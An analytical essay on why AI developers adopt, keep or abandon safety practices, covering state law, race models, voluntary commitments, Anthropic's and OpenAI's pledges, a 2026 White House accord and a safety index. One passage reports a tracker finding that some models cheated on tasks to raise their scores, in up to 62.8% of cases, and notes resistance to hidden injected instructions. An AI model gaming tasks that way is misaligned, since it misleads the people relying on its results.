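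The ban doesn't cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This makes it less likely that the state will punish an honest mistake, such as accidentally letting graders read chains of thought, as if it were fraud. A company that chose not to look for its own mistakes might also try to use the exception, but it would have to show that it was reasonable to vouch for a practice it hadn't checked.

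SB 53 may do more to help the state detect false claims than to punish them. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must keep the full text for five years. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries, so state officials will know more about internal practices than other outsiders do. Illinois's audits go further, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work.

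### Restraint among rivals

A developer may also limit itself in the hope that rivals will do the same. In their petition, the employees argue that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing developers get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Restraint by one developer achieves much less, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. A company that mainly wanted a slower race would therefore do better to campaign for a common rule than to slow down alone.

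Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about what companies can achieve without a government. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose that progress at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety knowledge would let profits grow by 2% a year. If racing brought a constant risk of disaster above 2% a year, both firms would earn more by keeping pace together than by racing together.

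The two firms might race anyway, because at intermediate levels of risk the model has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. A firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build a large lead before the other reacts.

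A company that cared only about profit might still slow down if it believed the danger was great and could see its rival slowing too. Such a company would want its rivals to let in outside evaluators, but it would have little reason to adopt safety practices that rivals could never observe.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when rivals can make binding promises to each other. In their model, two development teams race for about 100 rounds. Each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The winner takes a large prize, which the teams share if they tie. A winner that skipped the precautions may lose everything in a disaster.

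If both teams skip the precautions, they finish 1.5 times as fast, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round unless there is a disaster. Both do better if they both take precautions when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But a team that skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize, and this draws teams towards skipping them until the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams therefore tend to skip precautions even though they would be better off if all took them.

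Before the race, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct if both teams commit | Conduct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful, and punishes a partner that cheats | Skips precautions |
| Member that never punishes | Yes | Careful | Skips precautions |
| Cheat | Yes | Skips precautions | Skips precautions |
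| Independent careful team | No | Does not arise | Careful |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Skips precautions |

Punishment slows the cheat down. In one version, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7. Teams then tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Open risk-takers come to dominate when the risk of disaster is low, enforcers when it is moderate, and independent careful teams when it is high. When punishing slows the enforcer more, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

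Han and colleagues compared this with punishing every team that skips precautions, whether or not it had promised to take them. That policy also suppressed risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. Voluntary commitments avoid this problem because a team can decline to promise. They still discourage recklessness at moderate risk because enforcers do not take precautions themselves when a partner refuses to commit.

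Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to AI developers. First, the model includes only the loss a disaster causes to the team that took the risk, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable. If it included the harm to everyone else, far less risk-taking would be beneficial. Second, the model assumes that teams can see whether their partner kept its promise, which real developers often can't.

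Developers may not believe each other's warnings either. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two developers that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model produces a trap in which both developers, afraid of losing their place in the race, require too high a level of risk before they act. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together.

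Selective disclosure makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks a new kind of model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a developer runs the test once and always reports the result, a flag should raise the rival's estimate to about 67%. If the developer runs five independent tests of this quality and reveals only that at least one flagged the model, the estimate should rise to just 38%, because about 41% of safe models would be flagged at least once.

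A rival that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran may suspect the developer of exaggerating the danger to make others slow down. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves. A developer that wanted to coordinate should therefore share whole sets of results, including reassuring ones.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, even a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-take-all race unless it led governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* points out that most existing models assume such a race. Shared safety tests or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could give companies more reason to cooperate.

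### What each explanation predicts

Signalling to outsiders, bonding among insiders and sincere belief can all lead a developer to announce and carry out the same practice. But these explanations predict different behavior when one of the company's audiences can't see the practice or when its cost rises.

| Question | Signalling to outsiders | Internal bond | Sincere belief | Where predictions coincide |
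|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the company tell, and when? | Customers, investors or officials, before they make decisions that affect the company | Staff and recruits, early and in enough detail to convince them | Anyone who can help to reduce the danger, even when the news is embarrassing | All three predict telling the staff who must carry out the practice |
| What happens to practices that outsiders can't see? | The company neglects them unless it expects them to come to light | It keeps those that staff notice and value | It keeps those that it thinks work | Bond and belief both protect effective practices that staff can see |
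| What does it cut first when money is short? | The least visible practices | Those that staff would miss least | Those that reduce danger least for their cost | All three predict cutting a hidden practice that staff don't value and that does little good |
| What changes when competition for staff increases? | Little, unless outsiders are watching how the company treats its staff | It spends more on practices that staff value | Little | Signalling and belief |
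| What does it do after a breach? | It makes visible repairs if outsiders know or may find out, and otherwise stays quiet | It explains itself to staff who know or may find out | It fixes the fault and looks for others, whoever knows | All three predict a repair after a breach that everyone has heard about |

The most useful cases are practices that only one audience can see. If a company keeps an expensive practice that its staff value and outsiders know nothing about, signalling is a poor explanation, but bonding and belief both remain possible. A safeguard that even most staff don't know about would help separate those two. For example, a check on the training process that only a few engineers know about, and that brings no commercial benefit, would be better evidence of belief than secret protection of model weights, which the company would want anyway to prevent theft.

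Breaches can also be informative if the company discovers them first. A company concerned only with its public image would admit a breach if it expected a leak, or if it thought admitting it would make its other claims more credible. A prompt public admission is therefore consistent with both signalling and belief. A company that fixes a fault privately and warns a rival that may have the same fault gives stronger evidence of belief, although outsiders may never learn of it.

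Competition for staff is harder to use as a test. Developers tend to compete for researchers, customers and investors at the same time, so any of these could explain more spending on safety during a boom. Comparing practices within one company would be a better test. If bonding is important, a shortage of researchers should mainly increase spending on the practices that researchers care about, and should not increase spending on a practice that investors like but researchers resent.

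Each of the other motives should produce a different pattern of behavior. A company that acts only to satisfy the law should do the legal minimum and start close to the date the requirement takes effect. One that imitates its peers should adopt practices after they become common and spend little on them. A company that hopes to coordinate with rivals should restrain itself only if they do the same.

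### Why the motive matters

In March 2026 Anthropic consulted about 15 religious thinkers on how Claude should behave. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts there is much point in asking whether AI executives mean what they say. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, she suggests it may make more sense to ask whether a company's conduct is ethical, whatever its intentions, and to keep in mind the incentives its business model creates.

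Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University, who took part in the meetings, thought Anthropic was sincere. He argued that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence and that the company would find it hard to recover from the backlash. If he is right, that risk would give even an insincere company an incentive to take the meetings seriously.

Véliz is right about judging what a company has already done, because a safeguard can work or fail whatever the motive behind it. But outsiders also need to predict what a company will do next, and motive matters for that.

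Suppose two developers each spend 100 on the same practice. The first values the reduction in danger at 90, the loyalty of its staff at 20 and the approval of outsiders at 20. The second values them at 10, 20 and 100. The practice is worth 130 to each of them, so both adopt it, and an observer who saw only their conduct would rate them equally.

If outsiders lose interest, the practice is still worth 110 to the first developer, which keeps it, but only 30 to the second, which drops it. But if the cost also rises to 120, the first developer will drop the practice too, even though its belief in the danger hasn't changed.

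An observer who doesn't know what a company's executives are thinking can still watch what the company does when a journalist stops asking about a practice, when a law makes it compulsory, or when a rival releases a better product. These events change the incentives that Véliz wants people to consider, and the company's response shows which of those incentives it was acting on.

Such evidence can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper gives two reasons why a credible signal today may be a poor guide to later conduct. The country may become so powerful that the old costs no longer matter to it, or its intentions may change as its leaders change their minds or leave office. A developer can change in the same ways. A penalty that would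 worry it today may seem trivial once its models earn far more, and the executives who believed in a practice may leave before the company builds the model it was meant for.

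## Written promises and how far they were kept

Outsiders can compare a company's written promise with what the company does after its leaders, rivals or finances change. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

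### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Signatories made broad commitments, such as protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question that could be answered yes from its own published documents. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. Much of their disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

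Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, took the top six places. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second round, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments. If so, a high score may only show that a company promised what it was already doing.

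Scores also varied widely between commitments. The last column of the table is a rough judgement and not part of the study.

| Commitment | Average score | Can outsiders see the promised act itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin | 92% | Yes, in the product |
| Reporting what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% | Yes, because publishing is the promised act |
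| Researching risks to society; protecting privacy and children | 55% | Partly |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 53% | Mostly not |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only if the company publishes the results |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Yes, because a secret reward attracts nobody |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | No |

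The top score is inflated because companies that made no audio or images received credit for marking them. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. For protecting model weights, Wang and colleagues give 17% in one place and 23% in another, the lowest score either way. Scoring Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0% in the first figure and 100% in the second would produce exactly this difference.

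The three commitments marked "yes" average about 63%, while red-teaming, information-sharing and protecting weights average about 37%. The gap seems to favour the signalling explanation, but it can't show whether companies kept their hidden promises less often than their visible ones, because the researchers counted only public evidence. A company that protected its weights well and wrote nothing about it scored zero, and companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security. If all 16 companies had protected their weights and only a quarter had described how, the average would have been around 25%.

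Promises to publish something allow a fairer comparison, because a company that publishes nothing has broken them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Outsiders could see both kinds of report equally well, so visibility can't explain the gap. A report on a model's abilities also advertises the model, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards it. All five companies that reported safety evaluations belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so some of the others may have thought their models too weak to need such tests. Still, eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting faults, which have to be public to work. Visibility alone was not enough to make companies keep promises that brought them little benefit.

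### OpenAI's 20% for Superalignment

A score sheet shows little about what happens after a company breaks a promise. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges AI governance partly by the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability. The test requires that others can observe what an organisation does, and that a competent body can make the organisation justify itself and can impose consequences.

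OpenAI's best-known promise about computing power failed the first of these tests. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's supply later grew fivefold, the team's share could shrink to 4% without the company breaking its promise. If OpenAI meant the total to last four years, the team would get an average of only 5% of the 2023 supply each year.

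In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it had never received close to the promised 20%. The sources also said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the figure. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Outsiders could not detect the shortage during the ten months it lasted and learned of it only because former insiders spoke about it.

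That August, Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts across the whole company. This is much easier to fulfil, because almost any product needs some work that a company could call safety, such as stopping a chatbot from giving abusive answers. The original pledge was for research into systems that did not yet exist. Outsiders could not check either version.

OpenAI lost two senior researchers and received bad publicity, but no regulator penalised it. In October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early that year. They may have disapproved of the broken promise, but OpenAI had no trouble raising money.

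The episode fits poorly with the idea that developers adopt costly safety practices to win the loyalty of their own staff. OpenAI's announcement also invited researchers to apply, and the people it attracted would notice if the chips did not arrive. If OpenAI made the pledge to win their loyalty, it had strong reason to keep it, whereas if it only wanted to impress outsiders, it could expect to break the pledge unnoticed, at least for a while. Or OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it, and then found that ChatGPT's customers needed the same chips.

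### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is public, so outsiders can track it much more closely than they could track OpenAI's chips. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could build the safeguards. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

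Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. In October 2024 it added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it said, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. It also admitted finishing one set of tests three days late under the old rules, a delay that an outsider would have struggled to discover.

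In 2025 Anthropic both expanded and loosened its safety policy. In March it added new capability thresholds. In mid-May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who already had access to systems that handle the model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drew attention to the change. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need level 3, so it went beyond its policy's requirements by applying the safeguards as a precaution.

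Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the central pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

The new condition makes a pause much less likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's models become too capable for its safeguards, and a 25% chance that it would have a significant lead then. There would be a 30% chance that the old promise required a pause, but only a 7.5% chance that the new one did. It would also be harder to notice if Anthropic broke the new promise, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how good their unreleased models are, and Anthropic itself would judge whether its lead was significant.

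In exchange, Anthropic took on regular duties, including publishing reports on the risks of its models. METR's criticism of the first report shows that these reports can be useful to outsiders. Outsiders can notice a missing or badly argued report within months, whereas a promise to pause would have been tested only in a crisis. Publishing reports is still a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training.

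The change did Anthropic little harm that outsiders can measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade developers' safety practices, reports that reviewers accused the leading companies of "moving goalposts", but Anthropic still came first, with a score of 2.66. It had scored 2.64 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months before version 3.0. The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but Anthropic would probably have scored lower in 2026 if breaking its word had hurt it badly.

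### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing".

Each company that signed the US AI accord agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour and keep them from breaking into computer systems, give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring worked, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess it, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors report to the board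 committee, and there is no mention of reporting to the public in any of the four layers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories also have no common auditor or testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that such commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. The Accord did poorly on all three at first. The phrase "robust internal controls" could mean almost anything, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as companies that mainly sell models.

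The government's task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
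| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The meeting does make some lapses easier to notice, because by New Year's Day outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. They still won't know whether the auditor is any good or what it reports to the board. The Accord itself carries no penalty, but a company that falsely claimed to have the controls might break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

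As of early December no deadline had passed, so nobody could yet have broken the dated promises. Keeping them requires little change from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had embedded evaluators. It probably requires more from xAI, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in the first half of 2026 that the company had a meaningful safety team. If xAI has a working team and a serious auditor by February, the Accord will have changed something. At signing, though, the Accord was a case of pooling, since the institute's highest-ranked developer and one of the three it failed signed the same text.

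### Nine developers compared

The 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The experts based their grades on public material and an optional company survey, and the averaged grades convert to a score on which 4 is an A. The institute campaigns for stronger control of AI and says it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Score in the 2025 summer edition |
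|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | 1.06 |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | D- | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | D- | Not included |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | 0.37 |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | Not included |

A developer that promises little can score badly here without breaking its word. But three of the companies near the bottom did make a relevant promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft in time but missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, which it published in August. By June 2026, Z.ai still hadn't published a framework,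 and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The delays were public, which is further evidence that visibility alone doesn't make companies keep their word.

Mistral is the hardest case for the view that the differences follow the audiences developers need to convince. It is based in the EU, which has the most demanding AI law of any major market, and governments and large businesses are important customers. On the signalling account it should be eager to look careful, but it came last. Its customers may care more about having a European supplier than about catastrophic risk. The institute attributes Mistral's last place to its leaders playing down that risk and sometimes dismissing it, which fits the belief explanation better.

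xAI's conduct is harder to explain by its founder's beliefs. Elon Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. xAI's framework has thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. Musk may have decided that safety depends on his company catching up first, or his warnings may have little effect on how he runs it.

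The three Chinese developers answer mainly to the Chinese government, so they gain little from publishing promises in English about their own thresholds. The institute thinks their grades largely reflect China's regulations. A company could send the authorities detailed evidence of its safeguards and still do badly in an index that relies on public documents and a voluntary survey. The institute describes deferring to the government as "complete passivity". That may be a fair judgement on research into the most extreme risks, but it does not establish what the companies do internally.

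Workforce is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom left because they worried about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has attracted like-minded researchers since. Its high scores could come from its leaders' beliefs, its staff's expectations, or a reputation that helps it sell to cautious businesses. All three have been present from the start, and nine companies are too few to separate their effects.

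Good paperwork also doesn't guarantee well-behaved models. In December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often each one cheated to get a better score on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Those results match the index, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, from third-placed Google DeepMind, cheated in 62.8%. The comparison is not quite fair to Google, because Flash models are its cheaper line, and its best models were the hardest to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material they were reading.

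### Empty promises or first drafts?

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, says that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable replacement in place.

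On this view, companies gave up nothing by making the promises while dangerous models were far away, and dropped the promises as those models came closer. Meanwhile, the companies got credit for them, and governments could tell themselves that somebody was dealing with the problem.

Defenders of these revisions argue that nobody in 2023 knew how to write such a policy. Anthropic said from the outset that it expected to revise its own, and its procedure required the board to approve changes and the company to publish them before they took effect. Some early rules were bad. A fixed testing schedule can force a company to run tests when little has changed, and thresholds written before anyone had tried to measure them were bound to need correction. If companies could never amend a promise, cautious ones would make only vague promises.

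That defence is good for most of the revisions but weak for the most important one. Experience with testing gave Anthropic reasons to change its thresholds and schedules, but no comparable reason to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic could have made the same argument about less careful rivals in 2023, when it already had several. What had changed was how much it would probably lose by keeping the promise. But the critics go too far when they call the policies empty. Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards when its policy might not have required them, and it still publishes risk reports that outsiders can criticise.

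### What an open retreat reveals

OpenAI let its Superalignment pledge lapse without announcing it, while Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise. Anthropic's announcement is weak evidence of greater honesty, because the company had little choice. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. The law also fines developers for breaking their frameworks, which gave them a new reason to delete promises they doubted they could keep. The law doesn't fully explain why developers weakened their promises, because OpenAI had introduced its own exception before California passed it.

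If the pause pledge was meant to bind Anthropic, it did so only weakly, because Anthropic withdrew it and still kept its place at the top of the index. Outsiders should now discount similar pledges from any developer, including those that would have kept them. A company that cared only about its image would have left the pledge in place for as long as the threshold seemed remote. Anthropic's decision to withdraw it in February 2026 therefore suggests that the company thought it might soon have to honor the pledge, or at least that lawyers might soon read it closely.

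The effect on staff depends partly on how they learn that their company has retreated from a promise. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers found out when the company refused their requests for chips, and some of them resigned. Employees who hear a frank explanation before the public does may trust their leaders as much as before, particularly if they agree that one company pausing by itself would achieve little. But a pledge that leaders give up under competitive pressure can no longer serve as a credibility-enhancing display. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of its pledge has learned that there is a limit to what its leaders will sacrifice.

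The retreat is compatible with sincere belief, since a developer that wants a slower race may achieve more by campaigning for a common rule than by stopping alone. Dario Amodei has done roughly this. After calling on the industry in September to slow down, he published a second essay, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes as a five-part plan for legislation along with steps Anthropic had already taken alone. But a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals would also find this argument convenient, and calling for a law requires no sacrifice until the law passes. Cases where a developer gave something up while its competitors carried on would be better evidence of sincerity.

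## Costly decisions to delay, refuse or stop

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a working chatbot and chose not to release it. Unlike a written promise, that choice had an immediate commercial cost. Since then, developers have restricted new models, refused a government's terms and halted training. Outsiders learned of some of these decisions while they were in force and of others only afterwards.

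### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees when it finished training the first version of Claude. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training to spring 2022. That summer, according to Perrigo's 2024 Time profile *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei decided to keep Claude for internal safety testing instead of releasing it. He knew that a release could bring the company money and fame, but he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

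About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors rushed into the industry. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday quotes Amodei as calling it "very commercially expensive". Both judgements rely on hindsight, because no chatbot had attracted an audience like ChatGPT's by the summer of 2022. Anthropic was giving up only a chance of great success. If it saw a 5% chance of gaining $5 billion (invented figures), the expected cost was $250 million. That is still a huge sum for a company of 50 people, but it is a twentieth of what the loss would seem to be in hindsight.

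Anthropic disclosed the decision on 8 March 2023, roughly half a year after making it. It did so in two sentences of a long statement, in a passage about research that it generally does not publish. By then it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. NDTV dates the launch to the same month. The timing suited a company with a product to sell, but a company that wanted full credit for its sacrifice would probably have disclosed it more prominently.

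Anthropic was so small that nearly everyone there must have known that Claude existed and that Amodei was not releasing it. The decision could therefore work as a credibility-enhancing display for staff long before it could impress customers. Researchers also had a powerful model to study, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for existing.

OpenAI heard about the chatbot before the public did. Telecom Live's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that Altman reacted in late 2022 by telling employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

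Even a small company finds it hard to keep such a secret. If each of 50 employees had a 2% chance of mentioning the model to an outsider, there was a 64% chance that at least one would. Anthropic may therefore have expected people to find out about the delay, in which case it could have meant the delay as an unannounced signal. But the news that reached OpenAI was that a rival had a chatbot, and OpenAI responded by moving faster. If the four people are right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race that Amodei feared, and the leak may have made it start sooner.

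### CSET's report and the OpenAI board

In October 2023, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* presented Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. One of its authors, Helen Toner, worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. The sentence that caused the trouble, quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, credited Anthropic with waiting until another company had released a similar product, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. The report classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. Its other example of a company going beyond public statements was the system card OpenAI had published with GPT-4.

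Classifying Anthropic's delay as an installment cost is only partly right. The company lost possible sales every month it kept Claude off the market, and it could have ended the losses at any time by releasing the model, as is typical of installment costs. But outsiders could not see these losses, because they did not know Anthropic had Claude. CSET's definition of a costly signal also requires that the sender would suffer for backing down, and Anthropic would not have, because it had not promised anyone that it would wait.

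The delay in releasing Claude became a signal to the public only when it ended in March 2023, but it seems to have been an effective one. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety gave Amodei's warnings more credence than similar ones from Altman, because they took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money.

Altman objected to Toner's paper. He told her that it "could cause problems", according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The US Federal Trade Commission was then investigating how OpenAI collected data, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that Altman worried that regulators might suspect deeper problems at OpenAI if one of its own board members criticised it. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology. Altman accepted,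 and later told OpenAI's executives by email that he had reprimanded her.

The dispute soon became about Altman's honesty. People with knowledge of the conversations said he told other directors that one of them, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called that "absolutely false", while an OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. The Decoder reports that Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. On 16 November 2023 four directors voted to dismiss him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and OpenAI's largest investor backed Altman. He was chief executive again within days, and Toner left the board.

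The paper did not cause the dismissal by itself. The directors had also clashed with Altman over vacant board seats and a chip project he was discussing with investors. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that, after years of such episodes, the four of them could no longer believe what he told them. But Altman's reaction to the paper is useful evidence about signalling, which works only if outsiders compare developers and draw conclusions. The head of a leading developer evidently thought that regulators would do so.

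### Less flattering readings of the delay

Some critics told Perrigo that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure it complains about by building some of the most capable models. Its release of Claude 3 in March 2024 lends them some support, because the model was by some measures the most capable available to the public. The release also showed that the 2022 delay was not a lasting policy of staying behind the leaders. According to Tech Newsday, Amodei has since described the delay as a "one-time overhang", meaning that it gave some time before competition escalated.

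The delay may also have been a good investment. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, told Perrigo that the company was essentially betting that "a safer technology makes more money". A start-up with less cash than its rivals could benefit considerably from a reputation for caution, especially among researchers and investors who shared its worries. Some of Anthropic's earliest funding came from investors associated with effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did.

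Belief in the danger still explains the 2022 decision better than a wish to impress the public, because Anthropic gave up the sales months before it said anything publicly. A bond with staff is also a plausible explanation, because they saw Amodei make the decision. Belief and the bond with staff cannot be separated here, since most of Anthropic's staff in 2022 had joined because they shared its founders' beliefs.

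A later decision shows that earlier disclosure would have settled little about the motive. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for general release, and The Next Web reports that the company limited access to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI gave investors a different explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model widely.

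OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, and both explanations could be true. The public could immediately confirm that Mythos was not on sale, but it didn't know how much spare computing power Anthropic had, so it could judge the reason no better than it could with the first Claude.

### Two limits on military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US armed forces using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By refusing, it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million and being designated a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier it considers a threat to security. Anthropic received the label within days. According to The Next Web, no American company had received it before.

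Outsiders could verify this refusal more easily than almost any internal safety practice. Both sides argued in public, the government had no wish to make Anthropic look good, and judges later examined the evidence. Employees could follow the dispute in the news, but only those close to the negotiations knew the exact terms offered.

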